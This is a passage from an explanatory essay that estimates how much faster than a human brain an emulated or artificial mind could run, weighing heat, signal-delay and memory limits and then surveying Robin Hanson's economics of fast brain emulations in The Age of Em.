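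| Signals | 150 metres per second in the fastest fibres | 3 × 10^8 metres per second, the speed of light | 2 million |
| Heat | 1.5 × 10^-14 joules per synaptic event | 3 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit | 5 million |

He concluded that a brain a million times faster than a human one is physically possible "without shrinking the size, or running at lower temperatures", and without reversible or quantum computing. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in about eight and a half hours.

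The heat ratio allows the fast brain to stay the same size and temperature. If each synaptic event still used as much energy as it does now, a brain running a million times faster would give off 20 megawatts. If the energy per event fell five-millionfold, to the Landauer limit, the fast brain would give off 4 watts, less than the original.

In a note to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom makes the same three comparisons and puts each ratio at more than a million. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, the main text gives digital components a ten-millionfold advantage in speed and a two-millionfold advantage in communication. Ten million is the ratio of a processor's clock rate of two gigahertz to a neuron's firing rate of 200 times a second.

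*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of such speeds. He writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. The thesis estimate is about right, since four hours at that speed are equivalent to four and a half years. But several hours is too long for the teacup, which takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, or 75 minutes for the emulation.

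The ratios come from a transistor, a beam of light and an idealised erasure, and no single device achieves all three. A transistor in a recent graphics processor switches fast enough, but together with its share of the wiring it uses several thousand times the Landauer limit, and a device can approach that limit only by switching slowly. The ratios therefore show that none of these limits alone forbids a millionfold speedup, but proving that one is possible also requires a design that meets all three limits at once.

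### The cost of a synaptic event

The heat ratio is the hardest to establish, because nobody can measure the least energy a synapse needs for its work. A rough calculation starts from the brain's power, which NIST, the US standards institute, gives as 20 watts. If 10^14 synapses each handle one event a second, the energy per event is

20 / (10^14 × 1) = 2 × 10^-13 joules

Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at room temperature, 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, gives a ratio of about 70 million. Yudkowsky's ratio was 5 million because his figure for the energy was 13 times smaller. Using 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 would remove most of the difference.

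The event rate is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, so older figures were probably about ten times too high. The ratio ranges from 3.5 million, with 10^15 synapses and two events a second, to 700 million, with 10^14 synapses and one event every ten seconds.

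But the calculation also assumes that a synaptic event is equivalent to erasing one bit. NIST estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations a second. Dividing 20 watts by that number gives 2 × 10^-17 joules per operation, or only 7,000 times the Landauer limit. The two results differ only because the calculations define an operation differently.

### Cannell's case that the brain is efficient

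Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that one erased bit is the wrong standard. He gives three reasons for thinking that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size.

One reason is reliability. A switch stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and thermal motion sometimes pushes the bit over it. If the barrier has height E, the chance of an error is roughly

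exp(−E / kT)

At an energy of kT ln 2 per bit, the Landauer limit, the chance that thermal noise flips a bit is one half, so the bit is useless. At one electron-volt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), the chance is about one in 6 × 10^16, which is low enough for a computer but takes 56 times as much energy.

Cannell also argues that a synapse does much more than store a bit. It uses many charged atoms to multiply an incoming signal by a stored strength. The random error in a count of N atoms is about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits of precision, takes about 256² = 65,536 atoms. He rounds this to 100,000 and notes that a typical synaptic event moves about that many. At a tenth of an electron-volt each, 65,536 atoms need about 10^-15 joules, some 350,000 times the Landauer limit.

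The third use of energy is wiring. Cannell assumes that a signal in an ordinary wire or nerve fibre uses at least one electron-volt per nanometre. A nanometre is roughly the wavelength of an electron with that energy. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibre, so if each fibre carries ten bits a second, the signals alone need about a watt.

Cannell thinks this explains why brains are slow. Electronic circuits could switch a thousand times faster than neurons, even at the tiny voltages neurons use. But a brain a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. If the faster of these had to radiate its heat from its own surface, that surface would be hotter than the Sun's. An animal whose brain runs on 10 watts can have a small, fast memory or a huge, slow one, and Cannell thinks the huge one is more useful because a learner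 has to store decades of experience.

### The replies

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes all three energy requirements. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat. A multiplication doesn't have to use many atoms, either. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electron-volts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue synapse. Moving a bit takes no energy in principle, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

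Cannell replied in the comments that all this describes reversible computers, which almost nobody is trying to build, while his limits apply to "conventional computation". He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. They both cite the work of Michael Frank, who designs reversible hardware. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes the field's aim as combining reversible logic with hardware that dissipates almost no energy.

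Cannell has a good case against Yudkowsky's wording in 2008, when he said that his fast brain would not need reversible logic. A multiplication can use as little as 0.3 electron-volts only if none of its intermediate steps erases anything, which requires reversible logic. With ordinary logic, an 8-bit multiplier has several hundred gates, and each may erase a bit.

The claim about wiring is weaker. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that an office network cable sends 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts of electronics at each end. At 5 watts, that is

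5 / (10^10 × 100) = 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit per metre

Cannell's assumption of an electron-volt per nanometre implies 1.6 × 10^-10 joules per metre for reliable signals. A common cable uses about a thirtieth of that, and less even than his lower figure for weak signals with error correction. The cable is far too thick to wire a brain, but it shows that the energy needed depends on the wire's design and isn't fixed by a law about electrons. In a charged wire, the energy a signal needs to stand out from thermal noise doesn't depend on the wire's length. A signal ten times as strong as the noise needs 50 kT, or 1.3 electron-volts, for the whole wire. Real chips use far more because transistors cannot respond to such faint signals.

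Another reader, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, offered money for checks of Cannell's technical claims in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He promised to reward entries that moved the debate forward, without ruling on who was right. The physicist Steven Byrnes had thought that Cannell's wiring estimate was wrong but had mostly stayed out of the argument because he did not think it mattered directly for the dangers of AI. After the prize announcement, he debated the estimate with Cannell at length and wrote *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*.

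Yudkowsky himself replied that the brain's machinery looks wasteful. To pass on one impulse, a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and later pumps them back, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane and must be pumped out again. The physicist Jess Riedel had made a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). The nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than so short a message requires, and he thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit.

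Cannell answers that the precision comes from the large number of molecules. The number of bits per synapse therefore matters greatly, because each additional bit doubles the number of levels and so quadruples the number of atoms needed. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at about 5 bits, which requires only 1,024 atoms, one sixty-fourth of the number for 8 bits. But he argues that a few very precise synapses may account for most of the energy.

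### Which numbers decide the matter

A brain with 10^14 synaptic events a second would have 10^20 a second at a millionfold speedup. Each view of what an event involves then gives a different power for the fast brain:

| What each event involves | Least energy (joules) | Power at a millionfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^-21 | 0.3 watts |
| Multiplying 8-bit numbers with reversible logic | 5 × 10^-20 | 5 watts |
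| Erasing one bit in a reliable conventional switch | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 16 watts |
| Analogue multiplication with 5 bits of precision | 1.6 × 10^-17 | 1.6 kilowatts |
| Analogue multiplication with 8 bits of precision | 10^-15 | 100 kilowatts |
| The same, with Cannell's cost for wiring | 10^-14 | 1 megawatt |
| Whatever the brain does now | 2 × 10^-13 | 20 megawatts |

Whether a fast mind would run on the power of a light bulb or of a small town depends mostly on the precision of a synapse and the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. These numbers do not determine whether a fast mind is possible, because engineers can remove even 20 megawatts of heat. Cannell's comparison with the Sun assumes that the brain cools only by radiating. One of his readers calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of a hundredth of a square metre would carry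 away 400 megawatts if it warmed from 0 to 100 °C. Cannell's estimate for the millionfold brain, 10 megawatts, is less than Drexler allowed for his sapphire block.

The dispute was about whether an AI that had just matched the brain could quickly find much more efficient hardware, and Cannell's limits on conventional chips are relevant to that question. The argument that a fast mind is possible is only slightly weaker if its heat ratio is wrong. The mind would then need a large cooling system, and Yudkowsky's claim that it would need neither new kinds of computing nor more room would be much less certain.

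These figures all describe a machine whose parts do the work of synapses directly. A general-purpose computer that runs a detailed brain model may need far more energy, as the roadmap's higher levels of detail show.

### A thousand steps for each impulse

Heat depends on the total number of operations, but speed also depends on how many must happen one after another. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in more detail in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors can switch a billion times a second or more, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second. Suppose that the work of one impulse takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. The machine is still faster by a factor of

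10^9 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had the fastest neurons firing 1,000 times a second, which would reduce the factor to 1,000.

The calculation counts only operations done in sequence, and any number of transistors can work in parallel. Some readers overlooked this when they objected that an impulse involves far more than a thousand operations, since a neuron has thousands of synapses and even one multiplication takes thousands of transistors. A neuron model can add the inputs from 10,000 synapses in 14 rounds of pairwise addition. If each multiplication takes about eight clock cycles, a thousand cycles leave time for 125 multiplications in a row.

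Yudkowsky and Soares mean the figure to show how fast the abstract work of human-style thinking could go, not to predict what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its transmitters. The thousand steps cover the effect of an impulse as it travels, but not the neuron's "decision" whether to fire. Nobody knows how many steps that decision takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in sequence.

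For an emulation, the model's time step is a better guide to the possible speedup than the interval between impulses. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second has 10 milliseconds between impulses. A model with ion channels may advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or a hundred steps per interval. The original estimate of a thousand clock cycles per interval allows only ten cycles per step. That is barely enough for one multiplication, and the equations for ion channels need several in a row. If each step takes a hundred cycles, the speedup falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Simpler neuron models, with steps of a millisecond, fit the original estimate much better.

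The calculation also leaves out the time needed to fetch data. A processor typically waits about 100 nanoseconds for a number from its main memory. At a speedup of 10,000, that is a millisecond of the emulated brain's time. To avoid the wait, engineers would have to keep every synapse's strength next to the circuit that uses it, as the brain does. If each of 10^15 synapses had just a hundred transistors of its own, the machine would need 10^17 transistors, the number in half a million of the largest graphics processors. The biggest data centres have about that many processors, but their chips have a different design.

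Fetching data also uses energy. Cannell calculated how much it would take to bring 10^15 bits of synaptic data to a processor from memory chips 3 centimetres away. By his figure for wiring, each full transfer would use 3,000 joules, so a hundred transfers a second would use 300 kilowatts. At 10,000 times that rate, the memory wires alone would use 3 gigawatts. The brain avoids nearly all of this because its synaptic strengths stay in place and only the impulses travel, which according to Cannell means moving about 10,000 times fewer values.

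Processors then have to exchange impulses. A message between two processors in a data centre takes at least a microsecond, which is at least 10 milliseconds of simulated time for a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain. Neighbouring neurons in a brain affect each other within about a millisecond, so a machine that takes a microsecond per message can match that timing only at speedups below about 1,000.

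Cannell makes a related objection in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. He estimated that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics processors just to hold it. Those processors could run 1,000 copies of the network at the speed of a brain, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster. He thought a million processors would run a million copies. This slightly overstates the limit, because spreading one network across more processors leaves each with less memory to read at every step. The network therefore runs faster, until the time spent on messages between processors becomes the limit. That limit depends on present chips and the connections between them. New hardware could raise it a great deal, but existing hardware could not deliver the factor of 10,000 for an emulation.

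In his 2018 survey of the limits on fast computing, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg traces Amdahl's law to serial depth. Under that law, if 1 per cent of a program's running time goes on work that cannot be divided, extra processors can never make it more than a hundred times faster. Predicting the motion of three bodies that attract each other has great serial depth, because each position depends on the one before. A brain model is similar, though most of the work within each moment can be done in parallel.

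### How large a fast mind can be

Even with perfect processors, signals need time to travel. The fastest nerve signals cross a human brain in about a millisecond. If an emulation is to keep the timing of the original, its signals must cross it in a subjective millisecond, which at a speedup S is a millisecond divided by S. No signal travels faster than light, so the greatest width D is

D = c × (0.001 s) / S = 300 km / S

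| Speedup | Greatest width | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 metres | A large data centre |
| 10,000 | 30 metres | A swimming pool |
| 1 million | 30 centimetres | A desktop computer |
| 1 billion | 0.3 millimetres | A grain of sand |

In optical fibre, light travels at 70 per cent of its speed in a vacuum, so the real widths would be about a third smaller. At a millionfold speedup, the maximum width is still a little more than that of a human brain, so Yudkowsky could say that his fast brain need not shrink. Cannell similarly noticed that the fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in the time a neuron takes to fire, which is about as far as signals in a computer travel in one clock cycle.

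The limit is strict only for connections that take a millisecond in the brain. Many nerve fibres are much slower than the fastest ones, and a connection that takes 10 milliseconds in the brain could be ten times as long in the machine as one that takes a millisecond. A mind can also exceed the limit if it does not have to think as one unit. At a millionfold speedup, a signal through 20,000 kilometres of fibre to the other side of the Earth takes more than a subjective day, so two halves of a mind that far apart could exchange messages but not share a train of thought.

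Combining the size limit with heat gives a more informative bound. Let p be the power that a mind needs at normal speed. At a speedup of S it produces pS watts. The heat has to leave through a machine that gets smaller as S increases, and the area of one face shrinks as 1/S². In the design Drexler published in *Nanosystems*, coolant enters through one face of a centimetre cube and removes 100,000 watts. Suppose that larger and smaller machines can also remove 100,000 watts for each square centimetre of one face, or 10^9 watts per square metre. Then

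pS ≤ 10^9 × (300,000 / S)²

and the greatest speedup is

S = (9 × 10^19 / p)^(1/3)

A mind that needs 20 watts at normal speed, as a brain does, could run about 1.6 million times faster on a machine 18 centimetres wide that gives off 33 megawatts of heat. A mind that needs 20 kilowatts at normal speed could run about 160,000 times faster. One that needs 20 megawatts, roughly what the Frontier supercomputer would use for a simple model of every neuron and synapse, could run about 16,000 times faster, but its machine would use 330 gigawatts, a sizeable share of the world's electricity.

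The maximum speedup scales with the cube root of energy efficiency, so a thousandfold loss of efficiency reduces it by only a factor of ten. If each synaptic event erased only a single bit, at the Landauer limit, the maximum speedup would be about 700 million times. The estimates in the argument between Cannell and his critics span a factor of 70 million in energy, but only about 400 in the speed at which a mind could run.

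Memory sets another limit. The roadmap's model of individual neurons and synapses takes 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10^16 bits. Sandberg suggests that molecular storage might reach one bit per atom. At the density of diamond, the model would then fit in a cube 0.07 millimetres wide. Light could cross that cube quickly enough to allow a speedup of about 4 billion times, but this estimate leaves no atoms for processing, wiring or cooling. Yudkowsky and Soares write that physics permits minds "millions or billions" of times faster than ours. The higher figure is therefore close to the most that ordinary matter could allow for a brain-like mind.

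A fast mind would also see a dim world because, as Sandberg points out, a sensor that samples more often collects less light each time. At a millionfold speedup, a mind whose eyes gathered light for the same subjective time as ours would see a sunlit field about as dimly as we see one under a full moon. Its hands would be an even bigger problem, because a force takes time to travel along a limb, and longer if the limb is bigger. Small machines in bright surroundings therefore gain the most from thinking quickly.

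### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast any computer could be if the only constraints were the laws of physics. He used a result from quantum mechanics, the Margolus–Levitin limit, under which a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The largest possible energy of a one-kilogram computer is its entire mass, converted by E = mc² into 9 × 10^16 joules. The greatest number of operations per second is then

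2E / πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10^50

Sandberg reports the same figure, and a memory of about 10^31 bits for a one-litre computer. He compares the matter inside to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. The matter would hold as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases, all of it used for computing, and nobody knows how to contain or program it.

Computers made of ordinary matter have a much lower speed limit. At about 10^15 changes a second, each change involves more energy than it takes to break a chemical bond, so the computer starts to break apart.

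| Device or limit | Steps per second | Compared with the fastest neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Each bit of Lloyd's computer | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^16 times faster |
| Chemical bonds | 10^15 | 10^12 |
| Fast laboratory switches | 10^12 | 10^9 |
| Present processors, and Drexler's rods | about 10^9 | 10^6 |

Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below the speed limit for ordinary matter, but even that limit is a poor guide to what a useful computer could do. Light travels 300 nanometres in 10^-15 seconds, and a sphere of diamond with that radius contains about 20 billion atoms. At one bit per atom, a processor that took one step every 10^-15 seconds could reach only 2.5 gigabytes of data within a single step, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting for data stored farther away.

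Signal delay would limit the speed of a single mind in Lloyd's computer far more than the limit on operations would. Lloyd's limit is 5 × 10^32 times the 10^18 operations a second that the roadmap's simple neuron model needs, but light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the one-litre computer. If a mind ran 5 × 10^32 times faster than a brain, a signal would take more than a thousand trillion subjective years to cross it. If signals have to cross in a subjective millisecond, one mind could run only about 3 million times faster than a brain, hardly more than Yudkowsky's estimate for a machine of ordinary matter. The computer could use the rest of its capacity only by running more minds, and its memory would hold about 150 trillion of them.

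## Hanson's economy of emulations and the price of speed

Known physics may allow a mind to run a million times faster than a brain, but the speed people would choose depends on what it costs and what they gain from it. The economist Robin Hanson has worked on this question since the early 1990s. He assumes that emulation works and asks what a competitive economy would do with it.

### From feasibility to economics

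In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that human-level AI is very hard to write, so computers match the brain's power before anyone can program them to think. In his scenario, scientists meanwhile learn to model synapses and cells well enough for engineers to copy a whole brain without understanding it, as Drexler had proposed in 1986. Hanson only briefly discussed whether a good enough model exists. He thought one should, "though it may be hard to find", because ordinary physics is finite and local and brains survive small disturbances. He cited Merkle's slicing study for the scanning and took his computer design from Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

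Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person, and a "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, easy to copy and easy to run at different speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to improve them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that ordinary AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says that the necessary computers, scans and cell models will probably be ready within about a century.

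### Copies and wages

Most of Hanson's economic conclusions depend on copying rather than speed. His 1994 example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose lawyers charge $100 an hour, running an em costs $5 an hour, and this em considers life worth living on $10 an hour. She can borrow the money for another brain, make a copy, and let the copy repay the loan from its wages. She and her copies can repeat this until competition brings the rate down to about $10. Even if most em lawyers refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones are enough to lower the rate this far.

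Families of emulations ("ems") that invest their earnings in more copies of themselves would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson expected these ems to feel about the end of a short-lived copy much as people feel about forgetting a party because they were drunk. In Hanson's book, wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em once employers can choose among ems of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful tweaks. Humans would lose their wages, but those who owned enough shares or other capital could still get richer.

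Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Fast thinking adds little to growth in his account, because a kilo-em does the work of a thousand human-speed ems but costs about as much as all of them together.

Hanson notes that wages near subsistence have been normal for most of history. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this would not comfort a parent whose child was going to earn such wages.

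### What speed costs

A computer can update many parts of a brain model at the same time. If each processor handles 1,000 neurons one after another, doubling the number of processors means each handles only 500, and the em thinks twice as fast. The em then costs twice as much per hour but the same per thought. A company that hires a kilo-em for a day pays about as much as it would for 1,000 days of an em at human speed, and gets the same thinking done nearly three years sooner.

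In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed at which this proportion still holds the "top cheap" speed. He estimates it in two ways. Nerve signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and signals on a circuit board at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program can work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of those switching times, the speedup is

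0.02 / (10,000 × 1.5 × 10^-12) ≈ 1.3 million

Hanson concludes that speedups of at least a million seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. The condition matters because ordinary processors are hundreds of times slower than the laboratory circuit he used. At a billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, so the speedup is only 2,000, which is still enough for an economy of kilo-ems.

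Above the top cheap speed, each further increase costs more than the one before. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson guessed that the cost becomes infinite at a speedup of perhaps a billion.

Cost also stops being proportional to speed for very slow ems, because a mind takes up the same memory at any speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed as a ten-billionth of human speed. An em that had run at that speed since the Big Bang would have experienced about 17 months. Ems could retire cheaply at low speeds, but Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of outside time. A retiree at a millionth of human speed would experience that era as about a minute.

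### Renting hardware and paying for energy

Reversible hardware lets an em's owner trade energy for equipment. A reversible device turns less energy into heat if it works more slowly, just as a spoon meets less resistance if it moves slowly through honey. But slower devices do less work each, so the em needs more of them. Let f be the number of operations a device carries out each second, r its rent per second, and ef the cost of energy and cooling for one operation. Then

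cost per operation = r/f + ef

The total cost is lowest when the two terms are equal. This simple model matches Hanson's conclusion that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. If the rent falls to a quarter, the cheapest option is to run each device at half the speed, and the total cost halves.

It also shows why ems could change speed for a short time without changing hardware. If an em doubles the speed of its devices, the rent per thought halves and the energy per thought doubles. A thought that cost 50 cents in rent and 50 cents in energy now costs 25 cents in rent and a dollar in energy, 25 per cent more in total. The cooling system must also remove four times as much heat per second.

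Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of the emulations' cities. The pipes might bring in a slurry of ice and carry away nearly boiling water, in which case the hardware would be as hot as the water leaving it. A kilogram of ice absorbs about 330 kilojoules as it melts and another 420 as the water warms to 100 °C, so ice carries away almost twice as much heat as the same weight of cold water.

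Ems would still crowd together, because they work better when their colleagues are close. Hanson puts faster ems and those with highly connected jobs in the city centres, where the hardware is densest. He often places the very fastest at the edges, probably because they can talk normally only to ems a few metres away and so would gain little from a central location.

### Body size and distance

A limb half as long, made of the same material, vibrates twice as fast. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would therefore find it natural to control a body a thousandth of a person's height, or about 1.8 millimetres tall. In a full-sized body, each step would seem to take many minutes. Gravity would seem weak to the em in the small body, because an object dropped from a height of one millimetre takes 14 milliseconds to land, which the em would experience as 14 seconds.

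In 1994 Hanson worked out an example with Drexler's mechanical computers. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second at human speed. A person 7 millimetres tall would think and move about 260 times faster than we do, and so would need 2.6 × 10^17 instructions a second. Each of Drexler's processors runs a billion instructions a second on about 60 nanowatts, so the power is

(2.6 × 10^17 / 10^9) × (6 × 10^-8) ≈ 16 watts

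This is Hanson's figure. The processors also fit, filling about a fifth of the tiny skull. Hanson wrote that such people would "glow like Tinkerbell in air", or might live underwater to keep cool. In air they would indeed glow, because a body that size would have to be at about 1,800 kelvin to radiate 16 watts, which is hot enough to burn diamond. He suggested that larger, slower bodies could run much cooler with reversible computers.

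The example depends heavily on his estimate for the brain. The 2008 roadmap's figure for a model of individual neurons and synapses is a thousand times higher. At that figure, the same person would use 16 kilowatts, and the processors would take up about four times the volume of the whole body. A body about four centimetres tall, running 46 times faster than a person, would be large enough. Each doubling of height gives the processors eight times the room and halves the speed they must reach, so the required computing density falls to a sixteenth.

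A kilo-em's brain would not fit in its 1.8-millimetre body, even at Hanson's lower estimate. The brain could control the body remotely, as he had suggested in 1994, but not from too far away. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. For kilo-ems, Hanson puts the maximum distance at 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second.

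The same rule gives the other distances in this table. The last column assumes an optical fibre from London to New York, about 5,600 kilometres long.

| Speedup | Natural body height | Greatest distance for a meeting | Wait for a reply from New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 metres | 15,000 kilometres | 0.05 seconds |
| 260 | 7 millimetres | 58 kilometres | 14 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.8 millimetres | 15 kilometres | 53 seconds |
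| 1 million | 0.0018 millimetres | 15 metres | 15 hours |

A kilo-em in London could exchange letters with a colleague in New York but not have a conversation. At a millionfold speedup, even a colleague at the other end of a large building would be too far away to talk to. A vehicle that crosses a 15-kilometre city in a quarter of an hour would take more than ten days of a kilo-em's time, and a six-month flight to Mars would take 500 years. Hanson expects ems to make most things locally and to have very little interest in space travel.

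### Why a thousand times human speed

If thinking costs the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, there must be a reason other than cost to run slower. The engineer Keith Henson saw no such reason. Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems* quotes his view that people would run about a million times faster because intelligence is sexually attractive. Hanson thought that costs and the demands of work would determine the speed.

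In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson says that the first ems would run at about human speed, but that most would soon run at around a thousand times human speed, with a range of 250 to 4,000. This fits two of his other estimates. For an em's training to stay useful throughout a career of about a century, the em should experience that century in the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubles in a month, the em must run at least 1,200 times faster than a human. But ems who want to be able to meet anyone in a city 15 kilometres wide can't run much faster than a thousand times human speed.

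Hanson's estimate of the typical speed therefore depends on his forecast of economic growth as well as on computers. If the economy doubled once a year, a speedup of 100 would fit a century-long career into one doubling, and ems 150 kilometres apart could meet without noticeable delay. Hanson also expects the typical speed to fall slowly as cities grow.

Some jobs would call for other speeds. An em that controls a machine should react about as fast as the machine moves. One very fast manager could do the work of a thousand slower ones, without the disagreements that would arise among them. Employers might also run ems faster during sleep and leisure to shorten their time away from work. Running at the same speed helps ems talk to each other, so Hanson expects most to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it. An em that sleeps one step above its working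 speed gets eight hours of sleep in about one hour of its colleagues' time.

### Whether ems would stay human

Hanson can use what economists know about people only if ems remain like people. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson tacitly treats ems as fully human. Caplan wrote that if Hanson were neutral about that, about half of his book would concern biological humans, but only about 2 per cent does.

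Readers of another Econlib post by Caplan (2016) doubted that employers would want human-like workers at all. One pointed out that nobody needs a copy of the world's best lift operator, because passengers can press the buttons themselves. Another expected people to copy the best minds and then alter them until they were no longer much like humans.

Hanson argues that brains are too tangled to redesign. In a reply to critics on Overcoming Bias, he compared studying an emulated brain to trying to learn programming from someone else's badly organised code. He expects useful tweaks to accumulate slowly and perhaps add little value.

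Hanson's 1994 essay gives a reason to doubt his assumption that experimenters would make only minor improvements to ems. They could copy an em, change something, watch what happens and start again from exactly the same state, which no brain scientist can do today. If the em ran at a thousand times human speed, they could observe a year of its life in nine hours. They could keep a change that worked without understanding why it did. Most changes might do harm, but centuries of subjective time and unlimited identical test subjects might still lead to more than minor improvements.

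### Whether other AI would come first

Hanson based his timing on interviews with AI researchers who had worked in their fields for at least 20 years. He reports, in a talk and in *The Age of Em*, that they typically thought their field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total, so ems, which he expected within about one century, would arrive first. Machine learning has since advanced far faster than those answers implied.

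Some critics also objected that ems would build other kinds of AI within hours. A million excellent em researchers running a million times faster than humans might work a hundred billion times faster than the thousand average researchers of the past, and finish three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that research often grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours.

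His argument from cost is better. A million of these fast ems would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He estimated that the economy might double ten times between the first ems and human-level AI of other kinds. At one doubling a month, that would take ten months of calendar time, which a typical em would experience as at least ten centuries. But the ten doublings come from the same estimate of slow AI progress. A reader commented below the post that it had aged badly.

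In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argued that ems could still matter if AI came first. Old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking has survived beside cars. Human brains are at a disadvantage now because their hardware hardly improves, but ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they might win back some of the jobs humans had lost. He thought his book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of the world's income.

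This depends on AI remaining a collection of tools with different strengths. Hanson called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find an insight that lets a single system do nearly all mental work better than everything else. The development of language models partly fits his view, since several companies have improved them step by step. But one model can now do many kinds of mental work, which leaves fewer tasks for ems.

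### How many assumptions the forecast needs

A forecast that depends on many plausible assumptions can still be unlikely. If 20 independent assumptions each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 per cent. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson himself put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

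Hanson wanted *The Age of Em* to be a useful guide, even if some details were wrong. In the book, he gave it at least a 30 per cent chance of being one if his main assumptions hold, and at least 5 per cent overall. He later raised the overall figure to 80 per cent, after deciding that ems could compete with other AI. But his new claim is about the period after ems become as cheap as an ordinary worker, so a long delay would not count against it.

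The conclusions also don't all depend on one another. The prediction of low wages requires only cheap copying and a few willing ems, whatever their speed. The 15-kilometre limit on meetings depends only on the speed of light and a human-like reaction time. The estimate of typical speed is less certain, because it also depends on how fast the economy grows.

### Hanson since the arrival of language models

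Ten years after the book, Hanson said in the Info-Tech interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he still saw "a substantial chance" that ems would be the first human-level AI. But he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the age of em would come later than he had hoped.

Hanson's reason was that cultural evolution is failing. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful habits could die out while others spread. Now it has a few very large ones. Technology improves faster within a large culture, but he thinks too few cultures remain for competition between them to weed out harmful habits.

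On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson also predicts a long delay because of falling birth rates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. If the economy doubles every 24 years until population peaks in about 30 years, and then halves every 60 years, its total future output equals about 73 more years of growth at the present rate. After that much innovation, progress would nearly stop for centuries. Hanson writes that human-level AI would be hard to reach before then, despite the excitement over recent progress. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* calls the possibility an "off chance".

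Hanson had expected ems to take about a century, so by his own figures they would probably miss the deadline too. The calculation assumes that people remain the main source of innovation, and he agrees that cheap human-level AI would remove the problem. If AI takes over enough research before the population falls, growth could continue, but AI would then have arrived before ems. In the interview he said he still expected the age of em eventually, though perhaps only after our civilisation has declined and others have replaced it.

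## How arguments about superintelligence use fast emulations

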